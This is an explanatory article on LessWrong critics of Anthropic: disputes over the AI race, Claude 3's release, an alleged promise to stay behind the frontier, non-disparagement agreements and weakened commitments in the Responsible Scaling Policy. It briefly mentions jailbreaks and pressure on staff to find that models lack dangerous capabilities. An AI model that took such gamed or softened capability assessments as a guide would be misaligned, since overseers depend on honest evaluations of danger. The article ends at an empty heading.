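# LessWrong critics of Anthropic and the AI race

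## Anthropic's reasons for building frontier models, and who disputes them

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence (AI) company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. It calls itself a safety company, and it competes with OpenAI and Google to build the world's most capable models. Since 2024, a group of writers on the web forum LessWrong and the newsletter site Substack have argued that this competition defeats Anthropic's safety purpose. They say its releases, changing safety commitments and lobbying speed up the race that its founders wanted to make safer. The dispute is mostly about frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

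Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela founded Anthropic with a handful of other former OpenAI employees. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, dates the founding to 2020, but Kaplan (2023), a co-founder, dates it to 2021 in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*. Kahn reports that they left OpenAI partly because they thought it cared too much about commercial products and too little about safety. Anthropic then became a very large commercial success itself, growing from fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 to about 2,300 two years later. It raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

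### The argument of "Core Views"

Anthropic's reasoning goes back to its essay *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023). Premises 1 to 5 below restate that essay, and premise 6 is one that Amodei has stressed since.

1. AI may soon change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within a decade, because more computation makes models predictably more capable. The LessWrong critics mostly agree.
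2. Nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well, and competition could lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy ones. The critics agree, and many of them rate the danger higher than Anthropic does.
3. Safety research advances mainly by experiment, and some of the experiments that matter need frontier models. Some critics deny this.
4. An organization that puts safety first must therefore work with frontier models. Some critics deny this even if premise 3 holds.
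5. Such work may hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, but a careful company can keep the harm smaller than the good. The critics attack this premise more than any other.
6. A company that builds AI responsibly at the frontier will raise the standards of its rivals. Critics concede some of this and deny that it is enough.

Anthropic gave four reasons for premise 3. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, which uses a written set of principles to guide a model's training. Researchers need to see how their methods hold up as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of the danger. Anthropic granted that experiments on smaller models could in principle have been enough, but did not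 think they were.

Abilities sometimes appear abruptly as models grow. In an example from Anthropic's own research, models went from almost never adding three-digit numbers correctly to about 80% accuracy with a slight increase in size. Anthropic saw such surprises as a reason to study bigger models. A reader commenting under Anthropic's LessWrong post of the essay thought they were a reason to stop enlarging models and first work out what had changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, two successive OpenAI models. If nobody can foresee when new abilities will emerge, dangerous ones could also appear without warning. The strength of this argument depends on whether dangerous abilities first appear in weak forms that researchers can study safely, and in 2023 neither side could show whether they would.

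Anthropic described three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic kind, existing techniques are nearly sufficient. In the intermediate kind, safety takes a large scientific effort that can succeed. In the pessimistic kind, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and sound the alarm. But in that case, building ever larger models is itself the danger. An Anthropic employee wrote in the comments that opinion inside the company averaged out to a roughly even spread across the three, and that a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic kind would be "absolutely terrifying". A commenter who otherwise found the essay cogent replied that one in three was a high chance of something to be accelerating towards.

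That commenter worried mainly about race dynamics, the pressure on each AI developer to move faster or take less care because its rivals might get ahead. Frontier models are expensive to train, so a lab that wants them has to raise money, which seems to require releases and deals with large technology firms. The commenter agreed that each of those steps is reasonable by itself but argued that together they speed up the race.

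Anthropic had acknowledged that it must avoid safety-motivated research that "accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies", but also that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems. In 2023 it said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable. It had also trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research until the gap to the best public models had narrowed. It is much less clear why this restraint should last. Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, complained in an undated note that the essay does not discuss how Anthropic's conduct would affect other labs. He added that it does not discuss incentives either, although founders, funders and employees would all face strong ones to accelerate.

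Anthropic has since offered two things that bear on this complaint. One is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary policy on safeguards and assessments for increasingly capable models. The first version, published in September 2023, carried out the essay's plan to promise publicly that Anthropic would develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Anthropic has since revised the policy, and much of the dispute is about those revisions. The other is the "race to the top", Anthropic's name for its aim of getting rivals to adopt safe practices by showing that they are compatible with commercial success. In an October 2026 reply, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei called the forces behind this race "hugely more effective" when the company practicing them is at the frontier.

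The race to the top gives Anthropic a reason to lead, because its aim is to influence rivals, whereas a lab can do relevant safety experiments from slightly behind the leaders. In 2023, a LessWrong commenter reported hearing from an Anthropic employee that the company planned to stay near the front without leading, to avoid feeding race dynamics. After Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, whether it had ever promised this became contentious.

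### LessWrong and the range of its critics

LessWrong is a forum for long essays on reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. Its opinion matters to Anthropic because the company has drawn money and staff from the same circle. The title of one discussion there, *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, names three early backers. In it, one investor recalls hesitating over whether investing would signal approval and discussing the question with "nate & eliezer" (Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to be lethal by default). In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move to Anthropic to help design Claude's character, after years of researching AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Anthropic's employees also post on the forum and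 answer critics there, as they did under "Core Views".

The critics disagree about how bad Anthropic is. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what is needed. Mowshowitz's verdict depends on how hard the problem is. If operational excellence and real concern for the future are enough to solve it, Anthropic could plausibly supply them, but if it is much harder than that, Mowshowitz thinks things look grim for everyone. But in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to an essay by Amodei, Mowshowitz read Amodei as affirming a commitment to racing, and broadly agreed with two harsher critics, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

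Mikhail Samin, who directs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, holds that work on making models more capable at Anthropic is net harmful because the company's part in the race makes a fatal outcome earlier and more likely. Samin takes no strong position on alignment work there (research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). Samin disagrees with people who would refuse to do capabilities work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind but do it at Anthropic because they think the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. A forum user more sympathetic to the company replied that without Anthropic, the same investors would pay the same researchers at other firms, which would lobby harder against regulation. Neither had a measurement of how outcomes would have differed had Anthropic acted otherwise.

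Another commenter invented a scale of influence on the future per dollar spent and gave median guesses of -100 for an average AI company and -75 for Anthropic. The figures are not based on any calculation and only illustrate how someone can consider Anthropic better than the others while thinking that all the companies do harm. The commenter thought that Anthropic makes things worse by adding competition, but that a superintelligence under its control would be slightly less likely to kill everyone than one under anyone else's. The commenter also saw a significant chance, though below one half, that Anthropic is the worst company in its actual consequences, because its partial concern for safety could create a false sense of security and so prevent good regulation. Another participant ranked Anthropic below OpenAI because it gives people who care about extinction the strongest incentive to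 keep quiet and join in.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, posting as So8res (2026), accuses Anthropic's leaders of inconsistency. Soares notes that leaders of AI companies acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and excuse themselves by saying that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than others. Soares is not sure whether that excuse is morally good enough, but argues that anyone who relies on it has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it necessary, and that Anthropic's leaders do not act as if they have that duty. One of Soares's examples is a September 2026 television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he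 said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

One interview is weak evidence about a whole company, and "Core Views" was blunter about catastrophe than Amodei was in it. The sympathizer's reply to Samin does little to answer Soares, though, because even if the race would go on without Anthropic, one can still ask whether the company is doing all it could to end it.

Ten days later, in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) tried to infer the company's plan from its conduct. By CA23's account, Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause there to use its lead for alignment research, then build far more capable systems and gamble on a "pivotal act", forum jargon for one decisive step that removes the danger from everyone else's AI. CA23 calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants that hardly anyone else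 has a fully worked-out plan, that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. An early objection is that, on present form, the lead would be less than a month, which leaves very little time for the alignment research.

Some of the criticism now comes from former staff. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team and quit in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) credits the company with valuable alignment research, useful precedents on transparency and real sacrifices, but finds its net impact hard to justify. The letter's most interesting point, which concerns premise 5, is that Anthropic's case for pushing the frontier depends on other developers being worse, so the people who make that case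 have a motive to keep thinking badly of them, especially OpenAI. A former team leader is a good witness to how people inside the company reason, but Zarkesh's further claim that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race needs evidence from outside the company.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before the share sale, *The MisAnthropic Statement* brought the complaint to a much wider public. It said Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control and give a few people too much power, yet still "races to build it first". It accused the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public while weakening its own pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it. The statement concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urged people to resist what it called a "reckless attempt to amass power in the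 name of the greater good".

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the statement, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'*. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the nonprofit said it was joining a coalition. But six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in the organization's newsletter that it had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories.

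Soares and Samin signed, as did the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professors Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig, three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Signers from the AI industry include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which champions openly shared models, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, also signed. He founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, so he is unlikely to object to Anthropic for speeding up AI development.

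The list of names shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but it is little guide to how many of them accept the LessWrong case. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, said the signers "disagree on almost everything" but share a fear of a company that mistakes its own dominance for the greater good.

The LessWrong critics make a narrower case that can be tested against events. They allege that Anthropic worsens the race in three ways: its releases push rivals to respond with stronger models sooner, it wins trust by promising to stop under certain conditions but abandons those promises when keeping them would mean losing the lead, and its lobbying weakens laws that could have bound every developer at once.

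## How frontier releases are said to speed up rivals

The claim that Anthropic's releases speed up the race depends on a guess about what its rivals would otherwise have done. After Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, Logan Riggs, an AI safety researcher, kept hearing that the release was "bad for race dynamics." Riggs thought the phrase lumped together several mechanisms and tried to separate them that same month.

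### What a rival would have to do differently

Riggs took OpenAI as the rival and considered two ways it might sacrifice safety. One was to test its next model, GPT-5, less before launch. To launch three months earlier, OpenAI would have to cut time from the main training run, the later training that shapes the model's behavior, the safety tests, or product development and user trials. GPT-5 would have to beat Claude 3, so OpenAI would be unlikely to cut either kind of training, which would leave the safety tests and the product work. Few people expected GPT-5 to be catastrophic, so Riggs worried mainly that a hurried launch would set a precedent for later, more dangerous models. But a botched launch could also lead to more testing the next time.

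Alternatively, OpenAI might move people and computing power from alignment research to making models more capable. Riggs doubted that it would reassign its existing alignment staff, who have different skills and motives, and thought outsiders would have heard if it had. But OpenAI had not yet allocated its future hires and chips, and with a smaller lead it might give fewer of them to alignment.

Riggs weighed two benefits against these harms. Anthropic's place near the frontier had probably led OpenAI to do more on safety, including writing its own version of Anthropic's scaling policy. A successful release also brings Anthropic money, and Riggs expected it to spend some of that on testing and alignment. Both benefits depend on Anthropic's safety work being good enough, because otherwise rivals copy inadequate methods and everyone feels safer than they should.

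The effect of a release depends on the rival's plans, as an invented example shows. Company A releases a strong model in March. Company B plans to launch its own in September after ten weeks of safety tests, which would uncover a dangerous flaw in the sixth week. If B keeps to its schedule, it finds and fixes the flaw, and A's release has done no harm to safety. If B's managers panic, stop the tests after the second week and launch eight weeks early, they sell the model with the flaw in it. An outsider who knows only the two launch dates cannot work out A's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened had A acted otherwise. The outsider would also need B's original schedule, which companies rarely publish.

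Riggs thought it unlikely that Claude 3 would make OpenAI release anything sooner. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed, writing that OpenAI was now "under a lot more pressure to release GPT-5 quickly". OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seventeen months after Claude 3. That doesn't look like a rush, but OpenAI may have hurried other models, and GPT-5 might have taken even longer without competition.

A rival may also react to a model's reputation more than to its real abilities, so Anthropic's marketing may matter almost as much as its engineering. One commenter imagined an internal OpenAI email urging staff to "move a bit faster" in case too many customers switched to Claude. The commenter said a model only slightly better than OpenAI's, or merely thought to be better, could prompt such an email.

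*Anthropic AI made the right call*, a LessWrong post defending the release, argued that it would instead slow rivals by reducing their funding. A company with a monopoly on the best model can charge high prices, so investors will put a great deal of money into it. If several companies have comparable models, investors cannot tell who will win and expect thinner profits, so they give OpenAI less money, a third as much in the post's rough illustration. A critic in another thread doubted that Anthropic had made it meaningfully harder for OpenAI to raise money. Neither side could show how much OpenAI would have raised without a comparable competitor.

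### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic's best evidence of restraint is that it held back the first Claude until after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. One participant in a LessWrong discussion said Anthropic deserved a fair bit of credit for this, since launching first would probably have brought it a lot of investment and publicity.

Oliver Habryka was less sure that the restraint had achieved anything. Habryka had the impression that word of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees, and guessed that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration and been impressed. Habryka gave this guess a probability of only about 30%, but called it the best among many possible explanations. Nobody in the discussion offered a witness or document to support it.

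A leak of this kind could still matter, because a competitor who learns that something is possible knows what to research. Riggs gave the example of OpenAI, whose GPT models write only forwards, releasing a feature that inserted text into the middle of a passage. An outside researcher could guess from the feature's existence alone that OpenAI had trained the model on passages whose middle paragraph had been moved to the end. Riggs treated such leakage as a separate problem from race dynamics and thought that Claude 3 might, at worst, have brought advanced AI forward by three months.

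The participant who had defended Anthropic replied that OpenAI may well have felt pressure from Claude but that releasing ChatGPT was still OpenAI's own act. This person ranked the options from best to worst by how much they speed up AI development: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, creating public excitement with demonstrations, and releasing a model to customers with the hype that accompanies it. Another participant accepted the ranking but said an option can be very bad even if others are worse. If Habryka's guess is right, Anthropic did harm without releasing anything, and keeping a model off the market is a much weaker safeguard than it seems.

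### How far Claude 3 moved the frontier

In its announcement of Claude 3, quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, Anthropic said the new model family "sets new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks" and described the largest model, Opus, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Anthropic also hypothesized that being at the frontier is the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes.

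The scores were less impressive than the wording suggested. Anthropic's table mostly compared Opus with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo. According to figures collected in the LessWrong post, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on every benchmark for which both had results. Opus was probably better on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but the newer version had no published score on it. Lech Mazur then tested the models on 267 word puzzles from *The New York Times*, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 to Opus's 27.3.

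Still, some users saw a real change. In *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, the programmer Simon Willison called it "a really big deal" that another company's model had consistently beaten GPT-4 on self-reported benchmarks, which none had done in the year since GPT-4 appeared. The commenter LawrenceC first wrote that Claude 3 did not substantially advance the frontier, and stood by that after a full day of working with it, but added that Opus was advancing the frontier "at least a little", especially in coding and mathematical reasoning, even though its benchmark scores had suggested the reverse in those areas.

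Habryka argued that Anthropic broke a promise by releasing Claude 3, but said it was "not really clear" whether the release increased the danger from AI. People in this debate often confuse the two charges.

Most LessWrong readers who voted on the second charge rejected it. In a poll of statements about Anthropic, "Deploying Claude 3 increased AI risk" drew a lot of disagreement. Habryka objected when someone took this result as approval of the release, because a reader can think a release did little damage and still think it broke a promise. The voters were self-selected and knew no more about OpenAI's plans than anyone else outside the company. One participant in the discussion also thought a lead as large as the one Anthropic advertised would have been dangerous, and that the release was not very dangerous only because the published benchmark results were misleading. The poll is therefore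 a poor guide to how the same readers would judge a larger advance. Mikhail Samin says new Anthropic models now routinely push the frontier.

A commenter under *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* made an early version of Soares's complaint. The commenter wanted Anthropic to call for a worldwide pause enforced by governments and to seek agreements with other labs to slow down, and argued that Anthropic could do both while staying in the race.

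### The founders' work at OpenAI

The LessWrong writer Remmelt Ellen makes a broader version of the charge about risk, arguing that Dario Amodei and colleagues who later founded Anthropic did the most to start the race while they were still at OpenAI. Ellen relies on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who reports that Amodei insisted on using all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer to train GPT-3, when people considered a few dozen chips a lot. In Hao's account, Amodei wanted to extend OpenAI's lead and did not want to release the results immediately. But OpenAI published the methods and then sold access to GPT-3, and other labs noticed. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 answered that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company.

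Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, responded to another part of the complaint, that investors worried about safety had helped launch another competitor. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money and that ordinary venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a better valuation. He acknowledged that sympathetic investors might have helped the company recruit its first staff, but he did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest.

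This is a reasonable defense of one investor's decision, because other people's money could have replaced Tallinn's. It is a much weaker defense of the founders. If Ellen and Hao are right about how unusual Amodei's plan for GPT-3 was, no one else was an obvious candidate to carry it out in 2019, although another company might have done so a few years later.

### The alleged promise

The charge that Anthropic broke a promise rests on what Amodei told people in private. The most important witness is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. According to the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Moskovitz came away from talking to Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Moskovitz's own statement has since been removed, but Raymond Arnold, one of LessWrong's main critics of Anthropic, says he saw it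 before then.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave a separate and more detailed account of a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. Gwern understood that Anthropic would invest heavily in larger models and do safety research on models at or beyond the frontier, but "would only release access to second-best models". The company would wait for someone else to raise the standard and then catch up, to avoid feeding the race or becoming irrelevant. Gwern thought the first two public versions of Claude fit this policy, since Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4.

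Samin later reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had the same impression as Moskovitz. FTX had bought $500 million of non-voting Anthropic shares. Samin's report is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than Gwern's.

Other evidence shows a general attitude more than a promise. In a footnote, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes an Anthropic employee, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, as saying that the company wanted to avoid "making things worse (advancing capabilities, race dynamics, etc)". The employee quoted in a 2023 comment on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* described a plan to stay near the front without leading. Critics also cited two podcast interviews with Amodei, but the commenter who collected them conceded that Amodei never ruled out pushing the frontier in either interview. Mowshowitz remembered hearing of the promise many times but could not find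 a source.

Anthropic's employees mostly deny that there was a commitment. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that looks for weaknesses in the company's safety work, wrote that before joining he never got the impression that Anthropic would not advance the state of the art. He understood the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models and improving them for the sake of safety research. By March 2024, he said, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had replaced this looser approach with written commitments. When someone cited another Anthropic employee's recollection that the belief had been widespread in 2022, Hubinger answered that people had talked about being careful with releases, but as "general thoughts about strategy".

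Habryka asked Hubinger whether he had checked with Anthropic's leaders what they had promised to whom. The reply in the thread was that the affair had been "an honest miscommunication coupled to a game of telephone". Habryka, who had talked to more of the people involved, offered to bet against that explanation. Hubinger is a good witness to what he heard, but he was not present for the conversations Moskovitz and Gwern describe. Both say they heard directly from Amodei, so a chain of retellings cannot explain their accounts.

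Anthropic's reported account of its policy is hard to reconcile with another defense, that Claude 3 kept the promise, if there was one, because it barely improved on GPT-4. A LessWrong commenter reported asking the company whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic said no, and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out.

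Arnold has set out six explanations for the conflict between these accounts:

1. Moskovitz and Gwern read more into Amodei's words than a reasonable listener would have.
2. Amodei communicated poorly, in a way that was perhaps understandable but predictably left people confused.
3. Amodei meant it at the time and later changed his mind, in which case denying that there was ever a commitment comes closer to lying.
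4. Amodei chose vague words that would reassure an important backer without committing Anthropic to anything.
5. Amodei lied to both of them.
6. Amodei was deceiving or confusing himself.

Arnold does not think it matters much which of the last five is true, because even the second is bad when someone is raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology, and all five are reasons to discount other reassuring things Amodei says. Arnold had raised Moskovitz's belief with several Anthropic employees at a social event. Some said that staying behind the frontier had been a priority in practice but never an explicit policy. The conversation then moved on, and Arnold now regrets not pursuing the subject.

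The first explanation is the hardest to believe, because two people who spoke to Amodei came away with much the same impression. The evidence doesn't clearly favor any of the others. One commenter's reconstruction fits the third. In it, Anthropic intended to stay at the frontier without advancing it much, but changed its plans around the time ChatGPT intensified the race. A leaked investor pitch from spring 2023 is consistent with such a change. It predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

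Several readers took the pitch as proof that Amodei had deceived either the investors or Moskovitz. Gwern, whose own account was part of the case against Amodei, disagreed, arguing that a company could keep its best model private, sell the second-best, and still discourage newcomers, because it could release the better model or cut prices whenever one of them became a threat. A critic replied that it would be surprising to ask investors for a billion dollars while promising never to sell a substantially better product than the main competitor. Gwern's reading is possible, but it requires "anyone" to mean only newcomers, and most investors would take the word to include OpenAI.

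Some readers blamed the people who had believed Anthropic's promise. One commenter thought that almost no company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars of investment could keep such a promise, whatever its leaders intended. Another had also expected Anthropic to break it, but pointed out that investors and early collaborators formed their view before the boom that followed ChatGPT, when restraint looked easier. The belief was useful to Anthropic, since engineers worried about safety prefer to work for a company that is not racing. Anthropic could have ended the confusion with a public statement, and *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, written three months after the Claude 3 launch, criticized the company for still not having made one.

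### The concealed non-disparagement agreements

In July 2024 Habryka disclosed that Anthropic had asked some departing employees to sign severance agreements that forbade them to criticize the company or to reveal that they had agreed not to. This is relevant to how far to trust Anthropic's denials. Similar agreements at OpenAI had become public in May, and OpenAI had backed down.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had recognized that the practice conflicted with its mission and had recently been removing the terms from its standard agreements. McCandlish said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns. McCandlish also expressed regret that "some previous agreements were unclear on this point". Habryka called that part "a straightforward lie", because the agreements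 Habryka had seen plainly required people to keep the clause secret. Neel Nanda, a former employee, confirmed that his own agreement had been very explicit and said Anthropic had since released him from it. According to Samin, at least one employee had objected to the clause and Anthropic had refused to change it.

Anthropic's critics have the better evidence on the wording of the agreements, since Nanda signed one. It is harder to say whether McCandlish knew that the description was wrong, and Anthropic gave up the clauses within weeks of the disclosure, if not before. The agreements are not direct evidence of what Amodei told Moskovitz. But they make it risky to infer much from former employees' silence before July 2024, because some of the people best placed to describe what Anthropic's leaders had promised had agreed not to criticize the company.

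## How the wish to stay ahead weakened the promise to stop

The most important commitment in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was a promise not to train or release more dangerous models until the company had safeguards to match. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026 and gave its competitors as the reason.

Some critics had expected this, because they see a loop in the reasoning of any company that races for the sake of safety. If a company believes the world is safer while it leads, it will stop only when its rivals do, because stopping alone would give the lead to someone it trusts less. Its rivals think the same way, so nobody stops, even if they would all prefer that everyone did. To break the loop, either one company has to stop first and take the risk, or a government has to stop them all.

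### The promises of 2023

In its first RSP, published in September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Models were then at ASL-2. A model at ASL-3 might, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and would need better protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic also promised to plan for a pause in advance, and to define the tests for each level before its models reached the level below.

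Anthropic later dropped both of these preparatory promises, and Mikhail Samin accuses it of removing commitments without announcing it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) supports him on the plan for a pause, which disappeared in October 2024. None of the changelog's eleven entries for that version mentions the removal. Anthropic did write there that it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so it still promised to stop if necessary but no longer promised to prepare for stopping.

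The record on the tests is more mixed, because Anthropic disclosed the change but in a place where few people would look. In the same changelog, under 31 March 2025, Anthropic says it decided not to maintain the commitment because capability thresholds do not come in neat levels. The shorter notes on its website (Anthropic, 2026) describe that version's new thresholds but leave out the abandoned promise. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, reported the change that May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards but without the detailed ASL-4 warning tests it had once promised. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated. Lovely later added that a marked-up copy linked from Anthropic's page does discuss the change.

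About a week before it released Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a foreign state. Anthropic announced the change on its website and explained that the danger of biological weapons came mainly from many users getting around a model's safeguards, not from an employee stealing the model. That may well be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it first had to meet it.

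### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026, and now argued that AI safety is a collective action problem because the danger depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its argument is half of the loop that the critics describe.

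The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that developers of models that could double the pace of AI progress be able to make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not steal the models and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects and keep logs of all critical development work. An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to competitors once such models arrive.

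| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All relevant competitors can show strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
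| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the situation that critics fear most. It follows from what the other rows leave out and does not appear in the appendix. Even the promises in the first two rows apply only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information and have to use its judgment.

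The previous policy also had an escape clause, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a dangerous threshold without adequate ones. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is now willing to cross such a threshold first.

Anthropic has since revised the policy without restoring the promise. In version 3.1 (April 2026), it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, as any company is. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold it accountable, request outside reviews of its risk reports. The newest version as of July 2026, version 3.3 (26 May), mainly revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

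### Karnofsky's defense

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it at length on the day it came out. He had helped develop the idea of RSPs in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and started pushing for the change a month later. He is married to Daniela Amodei, so he has a large financial interest in the company.

Karnofsky says he never expected RSPs to bring about a substantial voluntary pause. He wanted them to set targets that companies would be embarrassed to miss, and try out practices that governments could later require. Political support for strict rules turned out to be weak, and without such rules he does not think a careful company makes the world safer by stopping alone. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain if all held back, because he says some companies not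 far behind the leaders would see a pause purely as an opportunity. If he is right, those companies would not stop just because they trusted the others to stop too.

Karnofsky's second argument is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to misjudge its own models. Once models reached the next thresholds, the company would have needed enough security to keep out state-backed hackers. Its leaders thought this might well happen within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without something like a pause, potentially for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have meant declaring a pause that could do the company extreme damage. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result, but he wanted its staff to be able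 to report a danger without forcing the company to pause.

Some evidence supports this diagnosis. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out confidently that its models had crossed a lower threshold, the one for automating AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Subjective assessments are easier to bend. The remedy is more doubtful, because an honest report that a model has crossed a threshold achieves less if nothing has to happen as a result. Outside judges could reduce the temptation to bend the assessments while keeping the requirement to act on them, but version 3.0 only partly provides for this. It requires an outside review only when a risk report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has significantly redacted it, and the reviewers can criticize Anthropic but not stop it.

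Karnofsky's most persuasive argument is about the long period when nobody can show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused in such a period would look deluded, and that its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He can imagine cases where a company would be right to pause alone, and has described some in a private document, but he has very little confidence that anyone could define them in advance.

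He does credit the old policy with getting many departments to cooperate on strong protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The policy required this protection, and work on it might otherwise have stalled. He concludes that public goals work best when they are hard but achievable, and Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of such goals.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) suggests a less damaging way for a company to pause first. It would halt its frontier training, move its researchers to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. Irving was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports campaigning for a global pause but objects to people who campaign mainly for companies to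 "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". A temporary pause would limit how much of its lead a company could lose, which answers part of Karnofsky's case, but it does less to address his worry that a pause at the wrong time would look like crying wolf.

### What employees had said about the RSP

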